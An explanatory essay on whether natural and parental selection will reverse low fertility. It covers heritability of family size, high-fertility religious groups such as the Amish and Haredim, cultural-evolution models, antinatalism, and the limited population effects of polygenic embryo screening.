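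Arenberg and colleagues reach a similar result without the innovations. With only two types, a population can keep shrinking if too many of the high type's children become the low type. They also point out that even if the high type took over completely in Kolk's first model, that would not guarantee growth, because the model does not specify how many children the high type has. If the high type has 1.8 children per woman and the low type has 1.2, the high type will replace the low type and the population will still shrink.

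The disagreement is therefore about whether, as Collins and Page assume, resistance to past influences carries over to new ones. In a comment on Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, one of the two wrote that cultural explanations need to show how culture can keep counteracting an effect that accumulates over time. This is a fair demand, but culture accumulates too. Schools, cities and contraceptives outlast the generation that introduced them, and each new generation of children is exposed to them. In the post itself, the economist Robin Hanson finds it suspicious that selection did not restore fertility during the centuries in which the Greek and Roman empires declined. Without records of family size, this doubt is no easier to test than Fisher's opposite reading of the same period.

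### Mothers and daughters during the fall in birth rates

The link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes can also disappear for a time. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used the same family of surveys to study 40 developing countries. The main analysis covers 581,143 women, grouped by country and five-year period of birth. For each group, Vogl estimated how many more children a woman had by age 25 for each additional brother or sister she had. (Among women old enough to have finished having children, the slope at 25 was a good guide to the slope at 45.)

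Among the women born earliest, the link was weak and in many countries negative, so that women from large families had slightly fewer children than women from small ones. It became positive as birth rates fell further, with one of the clearest changes in Bolivia.

| Bolivian women born in | Extra children by age 25, per sibling | Extra years of schooling, per sibling |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1954 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
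| 1955–1964 | 0.01 | +0.06 |
| 1965–1974 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| 1975–1983 | 0.08 | −0.40 |

Schooling explains much of the pattern. Before birth rates fell, better-off parents had more children and could send them to school for longer. By the time those children grew up, women with more schooling were having smaller families, so daughters from the largest families were among the first to have few children. A generation later, poorer parents had the larger families, and their daughters left school earlier and had more children in turn.

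This makes today's birth rates a poor guide to which families will have the most descendants. A forecaster in 1950 who assumed that the largest families would keep their lead would have been wrong. The same evidence also suggests that part of the present link between parents' and children's family sizes comes from unequal schooling rather than from an inherited wish for children. That part would shrink if poorer girls stayed in school as long as richer ones.

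Vogl's results do support the idea that selection pushes fertility up once the link is positive. Vogl calculated the increase with what amounts to the breeder's equation, using the measured slope in place of heritability. The increase was about 4% in countries with fewer than three children per woman. For a country that averages 2.5 children, that is a tenth of a child, or a third of the increase per generation that Collins and Page assumed.

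The link may be stronger in rich countries, but estimates vary there too. Studies usually find that it has held steady or grown over time, but *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after adjustment for social and economic background, it was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s. Estimates also depend on the sample. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes the nineteenth-century research that apparently supplied Fisher's figures. Those thousand pairs had the highest correlation in that research, 0.21, while the correlation was only 0.04 for 4,418 pairs from a mixture of upper-class groups. The larger sample did not exclude mothers whose marriages ended early, and including them would have weakened the link.

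### Religious groups with large families

Some religious groups combine high fertility with high retention, which makes them the best candidates for a takeover. A simple test is to multiply the number of children per woman by retention and compare the result with the replacement level of 2.1. This test leaves out converts and assumes that people who stay in the group also keep its family size.

| Group | Children per woman | Retention | Children per woman who stay |
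|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, North America | 6.1 | about 85% | 5.2 |
| Ultra-Orthodox Jews, Israel | 6.2 | 86.5% | 5.4 |

Both groups pass easily. At these fertility rates, either could lose nearly two-thirds of its children and still hold steady.

The Amish are a Christian group of mostly rural families who limit their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number in North America at 421,200, up 32% since 2017, and estimates that it doubles about every 20 years. Almost all the growth comes from births. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish demography, told Penn State that he and his colleagues found only 154 people who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. Amish women marry at around 21, so generations are short and the population grows faster.

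At that rate the Amish would outnumber the present population of the United States in about 200 years. The calculation shows the power of steady doubling, but it is not a forecast, because the Amish depend on farmland, rural trades and a large outside society to do business with, and ten doublings would transform all three.

Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jewish, or Haredi, population has grown almost as fast. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million Haredim, 12.9% of Israel's population. They estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave, while 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join. The net loss reduces annual growth from 3.85% to 3.45%. Over forty years, the difference would leave the Haredi population about a seventh smaller than if nobody left or joined.

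Haredi fertility has changed more than we would expect of a fixed high-fertility type. It rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 by 2020 and was still at that level in 2023. Regev and Miletzky connect the rise with the ideal of a society in which men devote themselves to religious study. They suggest that housing costs, women's careers and cuts in child allowances contributed to the fall. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, find a similar decline, from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023.

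Fertility also varies widely within the community. Women average 7.0 children in the Hasidic stream, 6.6 in the Litvak stream and 5.3 in the Sephardic stream. Sephardic fertility was about 7 in the 1950s, fell to 4.9 in the 1970s, recovered to 6.9 by 2003 and then fell again. Genetic selection is far too slow to cause such swings within two generations.

If Haredi fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, Regev and Miletzky project that Haredim will make up about 23% of Israel's population in 2065. If it averages 5.0, they expect 18%. Both figures are well below the 32% in the official medium projection, which planners had previously used. Even 18% would be a large increase, but Haredim would become a majority only if conditions stayed favourable for much longer. Cahaner and Malach report that the average Haredi household pays a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance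 as other households. If Haredim became the majority, there would be fewer other taxpayers to support public services, so the way of life that goes with these large families might have to change.

A high-fertility group can keep its members and still lose its lead in fertility, as Arab citizens of Israel did. Their fertility rose from 3.4 children per woman in 1955 to 6.2 in 1973, and for most of the 1970s it was higher than that of the Haredim. It has since fallen to 2.6, close to the 2.3 of non-Haredi Jews. Someone using 1975 birth rates to predict which group would grow the most would have chosen Arab Israelis.

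People can therefore keep a group's identity without keeping its fertility. Thill, Litina and Zanaj (2025), in *Economics of Cultural Change*, note the same contrast among migrants to Europe and the United States, whose fertility norms move towards those of their new country relatively quickly while their religiosity lasts longer. A daughter can attend her parents' church every week but have two children where they had six. She would count as retained in a survey of religious retention, but as having switched types in the two-type model.

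Latter-day Saints (Mormons) are a harder case for the takeover argument. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 54% of Americans raised in the church still identify with it as adults, down from 70% in Pew's 2008 report. Without converts, keeping membership steady would take 3.9 children per woman at 54% retention, compared with three at 70%. The share of members with children at home also fell, from 49% to 37%, though an ageing membership could explain some of that drop. By a stricter measure, BYU Studies' *Key Findings at a Glance* reports that 42% of people raised in the church both identify with it and attend at least monthly, the highest such figure for any American religion.

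The Latter-day Saints' retention rate is closer to the American norm than the Amish rate is. Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (2025) found that 56% of adults still identify with their childhood religion, 35% have left it, and 9% were raised without a religion and still have none. So about six in ten of those raised in a religion still identify with it. A group with average retention and no converts would need about 3.5 children per woman to maintain its size, more than twice the current American average.

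### Selection for staying

However, retention may rise over time. The daughters who stay in a high-fertility group are those least attracted to outside life. If they pass this disposition on, through genes or upbringing, the next generation will be less likely to leave, and a shrinking group could start to grow.

The two-type model can include this by dividing the high type into two kinds of family. Both have 1.5 daughters per woman, but one kind keeps 80% of its daughters and the other keeps 40%. Suppose there are 50 women of each kind, so overall retention is 60%. Suppose also that daughters who stay keep their own daughters at the same rate as their mothers did.

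| Generation | Women from 80% families | Women from 40% families | Total | Overall retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 60% |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 67% |
| 2 | 72 | 18 | 90 | 72% |
| 3 | 86 | 11 | 97 | 76% |
| 4 | 104 | 6 | 110 | 78% |

With fixed retention, the group would have fallen to 66 women by the fourth generation. Here it falls to 90 and then recovers, although no family has changed its habits. The recovery depends on large, lasting differences between families. If a daughter's chance of leaving were unrelated to her mother's, overall retention would stay at 60% and the group would keep shrinking. Selection also cannot raise retention above that of the most loyal families, so a group whose most loyal families kept only 60% of their daughters would not recover.

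Some evidence fits this reply. Anderson says that fewer Amish seem to have left in recent years, but changes in schooling, work, or how the church treats young people could have the same effect. Among Latter-day Saints, retention fell by 16 percentage points between surveys less than a generation apart. Selection could not have caused a change that fast, and any selection for staying was too weak to prevent it.

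Better evidence would come from family records that cover several generations and include the people who left. If a tendency to stay runs in families, people whose aunts and uncles left should be more likely to leave than other members of the same congregation. Retention should also rise most in groups that used to lose many members, because families with many leavers have become rarer and not because all families keep more of their children. Researchers would also need to know how many children the leavers have. If former members still have four children each, and those children have three, some of the group's high fertility has spread outside it, and membership counts will underestimate that spread.

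## Traits that people can reverse or adopt

People can enter and leave some states by choice. Someone who decides at 25 never to have children may have three by 40. People also join and leave religions, and adopt or abandon antinatalism, the belief that having children is wrong. Selection has little effect on such a state, because people can enter it without descending from anyone already in it. Selection can change how common the state is only if people inherit a propensity to enter it.

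### Two cases

Suppose 100 of 1,000 adults hold a view that leads them to have no children. The other 900 have all the children, and 10% of those children adopt the view as adults, whoever their parents are. If this repeats every generation, the view stays at 10%. In the Price equation, with holders scored as 1 and everyone else as 0, the selection term is −0.1, because without new adopters the view would vanish in one generation. The transmission term is +0.1, so the two cancel.

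Suppose only half of the population is susceptible to the view, and children always inherit their parents' susceptibility or resistance. In each generation, 30% of susceptible people adopt the view and have no children, while everyone else has the same average number of children. The ratio of susceptible to resistant people then falls by 30% per generation.

| Generation | Susceptible | Adopters |
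|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 4% |

The adopters have no children in either case. The view declines only in the second case, where descent makes some children of non-adopters more likely than others to adopt it.

In reality, susceptibility is probably a matter of degree. If 12% of one half of a population and 8% of the other half adopted the view, five generations of selection would reduce the overall share of adopters only from 10% to 9.8%, and it could never fall below 8%. People may also be resistant to only one version of a view. If a new argument for childlessness persuaded 10% of the resistant people in the table's fifth generation, adopters would rise from 4% to 13% at once, undoing most of the decline.

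The effect of a belief on reproduction also depends on when a person holds it. Antinatalism does not reduce how many children a man has if he adopts it at 50, after raising three, or how many a woman has if she gives it up at 30 and then has the family she would have had anyway. Surveys of young adults' beliefs therefore overstate how strongly selection acts against a belief.

Only some couples once used birth control. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that this uneven use at first increased the part of the variation in family size due to social and economic differences, and that the spread of birth control later reduced the opportunity for selection. The review cites a study of birth intervals in which genetic differences accounted for about 15% of the variation in fertility, half the heritability that Collins and Page assumed.

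### Reaction norms

When behaviour depends on circumstances, what a person inherits is better described as a reaction norm, the rule that links circumstances to behaviour. One woman might have three children if housing were cheap and one if it were expensive, while another would have two either way. The first woman's reaction norm spreads where housing is cheap, and the second's spreads where it is expensive. A rise in housing costs can therefore reverse the direction of selection before anyone's genes have changed.

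Collins uses a similar idea to answer people who say that fertility depends on policy, incentives and women's opportunities. If people respond differently to a policy, and the differences are partly genetic, selection will favour those who respond by having more children. This is a good answer to the claim that environmental influence rules out selection. But it holds only if this policy or others that favour the same people last for many generations.

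The blogger persistentruminator, who opposes Collins's conclusion, doubts that circumstances are so stable. *Low Birth Rates Won't Correct Themselves Genetically* claims that neurotic people have fewer children than average in the West but more in Africa, especially in households where a man has several wives. The post gives no references for this claim, which is better taken as an illustration. The reversals described earlier, in the effects of wealth and in the link between mothers' and daughters' families in Bolivia, are firmer evidence. The post adds that norms shift everyone's behaviour at once. People fond of children might have had four in the early twentieth century and three later, even if they were just as fond of them.

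France is a natural test because its birth rate fell before that of any other European country, so selection has had the longest time to respond. Another blogger attributed France's relatively high fertility to this head start. persistentruminator's post, written in reply, attributes it to family policy and a culture that takes low birth rates seriously. Neither blogger gives data that would rule out the other's explanation. However, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link between French parents' and children's family sizes has weakened. On Collins's account, the link should weaken near the end of the process, once high-fertility families have taken over. French fertility has been below replacement since the 1970s, so those families have not taken over.

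### Rowthorn's model

People can join or leave a religion, but they may inherit an inclination towards being religious. The economist Robert Rowthorn modelled this combination in *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011). In the model, religious people have more children for purely cultural reasons, and genes affect only who is religious. People with a "religiosity" gene are more likely than others to stay in the religion they grew up in, or to join one if they grew up without one.

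People who leave the religion still carry the gene. They have smaller families than if they had stayed, but some of their children inherit the gene, and those children are more likely than their neighbours to join the religion and have large families. Leaving therefore slows the gene's spread but doesn't stop it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. In it, 60% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers are religious as adults, and religious people have three children each while everyone else has two. Carriers then average 2.6 children and non-carriers 2.2, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by 18% per generation. A gene that starts in 10% of the population reaches 37% after ten generations and eventually reaches everyone. Religious membership rises from 24% to 35% over the same ten generations but cannot exceed 60%, because 40% of carriers are not religious. If leaving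 became so common that only 30% of carriers were religious, the ratio would rise by less than 5% per generation.

In *Heritability of religion and fertility*, Collins summarises Rowthorn's results. When religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. When they have 1.3 times as many, a rare gene may take several hundred generations to become dominant. For groups with a very large advantage, such as the Amish, the gene spreads to most of the population within 20 generations, even if half of the members leave the group. That is still 500 years or more, during which the religion must keep favouring large families.

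Tom Rees, writing at Patheos (2011), joked that the model explains why nearly everyone in the world is now an Orthodox Jew. The joke is a little unfair, since the model needs a difference in fertility that may be recent, but Rees's serious objection is also that this difference may not always have existed. For much of its history the Catholic Church praised sexual restraint, and tens of thousands of its most devout followers lived as monks and nuns. Burma still had about 400,000 monks when Rees wrote. An inherited inclination to take religious commands seriously would lead to large families under a church that asks for them and to no children in a monastery. The religiosity gene therefore has a reaction norm, meaning that its effect depends on the environment, and Rowthorn's result holds only where the gene raises fertility.

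Rees also doubts that the descendants of people who leave a religion would return to it. He suggests that someone with an inherited liking for tradition might join a different traditional group, such as steam-engine enthusiasts. The liking would then persist without producing any extra children. Rowthorn speculated that the gene might make secular people more conservative and obedient to authority. If so, its spread through secular society would show in people's attitudes, but would add to the birth rate only when carriers returned to religion.

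The model also depends on religious inclination being heritable. The only estimate here comes from *Evolving towards God?*, an article in the student newspaper Varsity. According to the article, genes account for about 40% of a person's inclination to believe in God, probably through many genes with small effects. Rowthorn used a single gene to make the problem manageable. In Live Science's *Predisposition for Religion Can Spread Quickly*, he called the research "a purely speculative exercise".

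Marriage between religious and secular people could also change the outcome. Rowthorn's paper considers such marriages, but Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman (2012), in *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, criticised the assumption that everyone marries within their own group. They cite survey data in which 62% to 91% of marriages were within a religious group, depending on the group. In one of their examples, religious people have a 12% reproductive advantage whether or not they carry the gene, but carriers are more willing to marry outside their group, and only about 30% of the children of mixed marriages become religious. Under these conditions, the gene disappears. If the advantage is 11% for religious people without the gene and 12% for those with it, the population settles at a point where about 82% of people carry the gene and 65% are religious.

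These examples show how sensitive such models are, since a difference of one percentage point decides whether the gene vanishes or becomes common. They are weaker as a refutation of Rowthorn, in whose model the gene spreads because it makes people more likely to be religious. The gene in Creanza and colleagues' model affects whom people marry and how many children they have, but does not make anyone more likely to be religious.

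### The cultural-evolution account of low fertility

Researchers in cultural evolution study how beliefs and practices spread when people learn from one another. They explain small families as something people copy, or as a side effect of something else they copy, even though having small families leaves people with fewer descendants. Heidi Colleran's review, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, separates the question of how low fertility began from the questions of how it spread and what maintains it.

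Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd propose one explanation for the shift to small families. Far fewer people can become chief executives than parents, and competing for such a position takes time that could have gone to raising children. Those who succeed are more visible, so more people imitate them. People who copy their ambitions may end up with small families too, even if nobody recommends it.

Other models explain how a preference for small families spreads. Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman assumed that as a population becomes more educated, people learn more from teachers and less from parents. Then even a slight tendency for parents to pass on a preference for education helps the preference for small families spread. In a related model by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues, small families can spread even against strong selection for large ones if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little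 pressure to conform. The psychologist Lesley Newson and colleagues think relatives are slightly more likely than other people to encourage childbearing, so people who move to cities and talk mostly to colleagues and friends hear less encouragement.

Most of these models do not explain why death rates usually fell before birth rates did. In *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020) propose that lower death rates caused birth rates to fall. Their basic model has fast and slow reproducers in a population with limited room, and more people switch from fast to slow than the other way. In a full population, births only replace deaths, so if slow reproducers have 20% fewer births than fast ones, their growth rate is lower by 20% of the death rate.

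With a death rate of 4% a year, slow reproducers lose 0.8% a year relative to fast ones, and with a death rate of 1% they lose only 0.2%. If imitation gains them 0.5% a year in both cases, they die out in the first and spread in the second. In general, with birth rates r_f for fast reproducers and r_s for slow ones, and a net rate of switching β, slow reproducers take over completely when the death rate is below

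**r_s / (1 + (r_f − r_s)/β)**

and fast reproducers win when it is above the same expression with r_f in place of r_s at the top. Between the two thresholds both types persist.

In simulations, large falls in fertility took one to three generations, which is about as fast as the historical change. But the model assumes that slow reproducers are more influential, and the result depends on that assumption. The basic version also requires crowding to limit births or infant survival, which is a poor description of modern Europe. Wodarz and colleagues report that the result also holds in a version where the room for growth keeps increasing.

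The evidence that people copy small families is mixed. Colleran's review reports strong effects consistent with cultural transmission in populations where birth rates had already fallen far, but conflicting results from social network studies on whether women learn to use contraception from their contacts. It also cites a 2013 comparison by Mary Shenk and colleagues that found more support for economic explanations. Many of the models assume that people who use contraception want few children, but in sub-Saharan Africa users often have more children than non-users, perhaps because they use it to space births.

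Education's effect on family size is especially hard to interpret. A woman who stays in school longer meets new people and ideas, but she also gives up more income if she leaves work to raise children. Both explanations predict a smaller family. If her less educated neighbours also have smaller families, that would suggest that the new people and ideas matter, because her schooling does not raise the wages her neighbours would lose. This comparison is imperfect because places with more education often have better jobs for everyone.

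If people have small families because children are expensive, selection favours those whom the expense deters least. If they do so because they imitate others, it favours those who imitate less, or who imitate people with large families. But people also learn useful skills by imitating, so someone who ignored successful people entirely might have more children and be worse at supporting them. Cultural evolution researchers argue that social learning evolved because it was useful on the whole, even though it sometimes spreads practices that reduce fertility.

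### Whether antinatalists will breed themselves out

*Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) defines antinatalism as the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. Some antinatalists argue that having a child exposes someone to the risk of serious harm without their consent. As the first worked case shows, antinatalists could remain a constant share of the population without having children of their own, if other people's children kept adopting the view at the same rate. Their childlessness therefore does not imply that the view will die out, although this is a common reply to antinatalists.

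The selection argument is stronger if it concerns susceptibility to antinatalism rather than the view itself. People who want children have a reason to resist an argument against having them, and the twin evidence described earlier suggests that the number of children people want is partly heritable. Religious upbringing may add to the resistance. Antinatalists can also recruit only people whose parents had children, and many of those parents will have taught their children to value family life. An antinatalist who had children to pass the view on would be acting against it. Contraception has made the view much easier to act on, so selection against susceptible people should be stronger now than in the past.

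This selection would still be slow while antinatalists are rare. If 20% of people were susceptible and 5% of those became antinatalists who had no children, antinatalists would be 1% of the population. Even if susceptibility passed perfectly from parent to child, their share would take about 16 generations, or nearly 500 years, to fall to 0.5%. A persuasive book could double their number in ten years, and readers can keep adopting its view long after the writer has died without children.

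The traits that make people susceptible to antinatalism may also lead to large families in other circumstances. A person who worries a lot about harming others might become an antinatalist after reading one philosopher, but a parent of four if raised in a religion that treats having children as a duty. Selection against antinatalism would then remove these traits only to the extent that more people who have them read the philosopher than were raised in the religion.

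History gives some support to the view's defenders. Häyry and Sukenick describe Western philosophy as a reaction to antinatalist sentiments over 2,500 years, so selection has not eliminated those sentiments. But before reliable contraception, most married people who held them probably had children anyway. Monasteries are better evidence, because monks and nuns mostly stayed childless, and other people's children replaced them for centuries. Some families sent children to monasteries without asking them, though, so steady recruitment does not show that enough people wanted to join.

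There is little direct evidence that susceptibility to arguments against having children is inherited. In the twin study of childlessness discussed earlier, brothers and sisters did not resemble each other at all in whether they were childless. An inherited susceptibility should affect both sexes, so it was probably not a major cause of childlessness in that group. The study can't rule out a smaller effect, since many of its childless members may have wanted children.

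Selection is therefore more likely to make antinatalism somewhat rarer over many centuries than to eliminate it. Over the next hundred years, the number of antinatalists will depend mainly on how many people the arguments persuade. That number has no bearing on whether antinatalism is correct, because a sound argument remains sound even if fewer people accept it because those who did had fewer descendants.

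## Traits that parents choose for their children

Couples can choose how many children to have and, with help from a clinic, which children to have. The second choice can change a population even if family size doesn't vary. If all couples had two children and picked the tallest of the possible ones, each generation would be taller than the last, though tall people would have no more children than short people. In the Price equation, family size acts through the covariance term, while a choice among possible children acts through the transmission term, because it makes children differ on average from their parents.

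In breeder selection, an intelligent agent decides which individuals to produce or copy. Farmers do this with cattle, as do people who choose which AI systems to copy. A trait spreads because the people choosing want it, whether or not it leads anyone to have more children. A forecast of which traits will spread therefore has to start from what parents want and how many of them can get it.

### How much embryo selection can change

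In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each and read the DNA, and a company can then calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many gene variants on a trait. Parents who want more of the trait choose the embryo with the highest score.

Suppose a couple has five embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance in the trait. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

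**1.16 × 0.32 × 0.71 = 0.26 standard deviations**

The expected gain in a trait from choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos is the product of three numbers. The first is 1.16, because the best of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The second is the square root of 0.10, which converts standard deviations of the score into standard deviations of the trait. The third is the square root of one half, because the embryos are siblings. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* explains that siblings' scores centre on the midpoint between their parents' scores and have only about half the genetic variance of the general population.

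For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the gain is about 3.9 points per child. If 1% of births involve this choice, the population mean rises by 0.0026 standard deviations, or 0.04 IQ points. The next generation inherits this increase if gene effects are additive, but the mean keeps rising only if the next parents make the same choice. If 1% of parents made it in each of ten generations, the mean would rise by 0.4 IQ points over about 300 years. A generation that chose the opposite trait at the same rate would cancel one generation's gain.

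Differences in birth rates could easily outweigh an effect this small. If people with genetic variants for some trait had slightly fewer children, so that the trait's genetic mean fell by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, about 4% of couples would have to use embryo selection for the trait to keep the mean steady. But if every couple did so, the mean would rise by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation per generation, which is very fast by evolutionary standards.

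The calculation also assumes that parents choose on one score alone, that the 10% holds for differences between siblings, and that the score will still work in the environment where the child grows up. Most importantly, it assumes that the chosen embryo will become a child. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) point out in *PEStimate* that many transferred embryos fail to implant or miscarry, even when their chromosomes are normal. If the best embryo fails, the couple has to use the second best. The benefit therefore depends on how many of the embryos could have become children, and earlier models overestimated it because they counted all the embryos.

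The correction is large for a couple with five embryos. In their main comparison, Klausner and colleagues use a 40% chance of live birth for each embryo. At that rate, if the couple ends up with a child, the 1.16 in the formula falls to about 0.52.

| Variance explained by the score | Gain if every embryo could be born | Gain at a 40% live-birth rate | Population shift if 1% of births use it (40% rate) |
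|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.0008 SD |
| 10% | 0.26 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.0012 SD |
| 20% | 0.37 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.0016 SD |

Better scores bring diminishing returns, because the gain from selecting embryos rises with the square root of the variance the score explains. More embryos help even less. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical post on a genetics blog, the best possible score for educational attainment would add about ten months of schooling with ten embryos, and adding another ten months would take 1,000 embryos.

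### Accuracy, cost and uptake

The same post estimates that genetic scores could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ between siblings, while existing scores explain 4.9%. At that ceiling, choosing among ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ when retested after a month. Short and noisy tests make such ceilings look lower than they are, so the true ceiling for IQ may be higher. For behavioural traits in childhood, the post cites a finding that common gene variants explain an average of only 6% of the variance. Choosing among five embryos with a score that captured all of that variance would gain 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.09 after allowing for embryos that fail.

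Tests on siblings matter because scores can reflect differences between families that have nothing to do with a child's own genes. Klausner and colleagues note that one company's calculator uses data from unrelated people, which makes selection look more effective than it is. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* reported only modest accuracy for a breast cancer score in a study of 184 sisters with and without the disease. It also applied the score to 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles, an average of 5.6 per cycle. Five embryos per cycle is therefore a realistic number, but only for these patients, whom the study selected because they had several usable embryos.

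Screening can reduce disease risk more than these small shifts suggest. Geneticists often model a disease as a continuous liability, with everyone above some threshold falling ill. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and a polygenic score explains 10% of the liability. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would reduce the child's risk from 1% to about 0.4% if every embryo could be born, and to about 0.7% if each had a 40% chance of being born. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* found that merely excluding very high-risk embryos achieves little, so parents would have to choose the lowest-scoring embryo to get this benefit. Even so, if 1% of births involved such screening, cases in the whole population would fall by only about 0.3%.

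A large reduction in risk can also come with only a small change in health. In the blog post's simulation of selection against a body mass index above 40, selecting among ten embryos reduces the share of children above 40 by nearly 45%, but lowers the average index by only about one point. Someone whose index falls from 41 to 40 still has most of the same medical problems.

Axios (2025) reports that people who could conceive naturally but choose IVF to screen their embryos still account for a small share of IVF cycles, although the number of American babies born through assisted reproduction rose by 45% between 2013 and 2022. The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* reports that the company Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo for screening, on top of an average of $20,000 for a cycle of IVF. One cycle with five embryos screened would therefore cost $32,500.

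Law and medical opinion also limit uptake. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* contrasts legal caution in Germany with enthusiasm in Israel and a liberal market in the United States. A May 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, notes that the screening is not standard care and professional societies have warned against treating it as ready for clinics.

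More people express interest in embryo screening than use it. Live Science (2026) reports that many prospective parents have expressed interest when surveyed, and that companies now offer predictions for traits ranging from heart disease and depression to intelligence. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to screening, and someone who approves of screening for heart disease may not want to choose a child's personality. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* notes that clinicians, patients and ethicists have also raised concerns about its psychological and social effects. The 1% used above is therefore a generous assumption for the near future, particularly since it requires all the parents to want the same trait.

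### How screening can preserve a gene

Parents can screen out a disease without removing the gene that causes it. A recessive disease affects only people with two copies of a faulty gene, one from each parent. People with one copy are carriers and are usually healthy. When two carriers conceive, their child has a one in four chance of having the disease, a one in two chance of being a carrier and a one in four chance of having no faulty copy.

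Four typical conceptions therefore include four faulty copies of the gene, two of them in the affected child. If that child dies young and the parents do not replace it, two copies disappear. If the parents keep trying until they have another child who is unaffected, that child has a two-thirds chance of being a carrier. The replacement therefore restores two-thirds of a copy on average, so only 1.33 copies disappear. Replacement weakens selection against the gene by a third.

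Biologists use the term reproductive compensation when parents who lose a child or pregnancy have another child to replace it. *The impact of Fisher's reproductive compensation on raising equilibrium frequencies* (Hastings, 2023) credits the idea to Ronald Fisher in the 1940s. Even before screening existed, a mother who lost an infant could conceive again sooner than if the infant had lived, and parents who wanted a certain number of children often had another after a death. Screening makes replacement easier and spares the family a child's illness.

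In the long run, compensation makes the faulty gene more common. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are faulty, and let u be the rate at which mutation creates them. For a disease that always kills before adulthood, selection removes faulty copies at a rate of about q². The value of q stops changing when q² = u without compensation, or when (2/3)q² = u with full compensation. The second equilibrium is higher by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%, the figure Hastings reports from earlier work. The share of conceptions with the disease is q², so it rises by half, and more couples need screening.

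Selecting against embryos with two faulty copies of a gene makes the faulty version rarer only very slowly. If 1% of copies are faulty, ten generations of selection would reduce the share to about 0.91% if parents never replaced an affected embryo with another, and to 0.94% if they always did, ignoring new mutations. A couple could also remove the faulty version from their own family in one generation by choosing only embryos with no faulty copy. When parents have several healthy embryos to choose from, whether the faulty version persists depends on whether they avoid choosing carriers.

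For most recessive diseases, the one-third figure probably overstates the effect. Judd, Spence and colleagues examined 796 genes that medical databases list as purely recessive (*Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*, 2026). Faulty copies of nearly all these genes were rarer than the standard theory predicts, even for diseases that always kill. Judd and colleagues conclude that most of the selection acts on carriers, through effects too small for a doctor to notice. In UK Biobank data, 142 of the genes had a detectable effect in carriers on at least one of 161 measured traits.

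If nine-tenths of the selection against a gene acts on adult carriers, replacing affected pregnancies weakens total selection by only about 3%. This replacement, called reproductive compensation, could weaken selection more if carriers often die before birth or in infancy, because parents may replace them too. Hastings calculates that full compensation can nearly double the equilibrium frequency of harmful genes that have partial effects in carriers.

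An earlier study, *The population genetics of human disease*, found the opposite of Judd's result. It reported that known mutations for recessive lethal diseases were more common than theory predicts. But it looked at individual mutations that doctors had already identified, and doctors are more likely to have found the common ones. Judd and colleagues instead estimated the total for each gene, which avoids that bias but depends on a rough estimate of how many harmful mutations their method misses.

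### Assisted reproduction and the ability to conceive

Fertility treatment can also weaken selection on fecundity. In *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, Aitken (2024) imagines one couple who could have fifteen children but choose careers instead, and another who cannot conceive naturally but have three children through treatment. In such a society, genes for high fecundity bring little advantage. Aitken expects genes that reduce fecundity to accumulate, so the more one generation relies on treatment, the more the next will need it.

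The clearest mechanism involves the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to all their sons. Some men have a deletion in a region of this chromosome called AZFc that leaves them with very few sperm. Doctors can help such a man have a son through ICSI, a procedure that injects a single sperm into an egg. The son inherits the deletion and will probably need the same treatment to have children.

How common the deletion becomes depends on how many sons affected men have. If new deletions arise in a share u of men each generation, and affected men have on average a fraction f as many sons as other men, the deletion settles at a frequency of u/(1 − f). If u is 1 in 4,000 and affected men have no sons, the frequency stays at 1 in 4,000. If they have half as many sons as other men, it rises to 1 in 2,000. If they have nine-tenths as many, it approaches 1 in 400, but getting most of the way there takes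 more than twenty generations.

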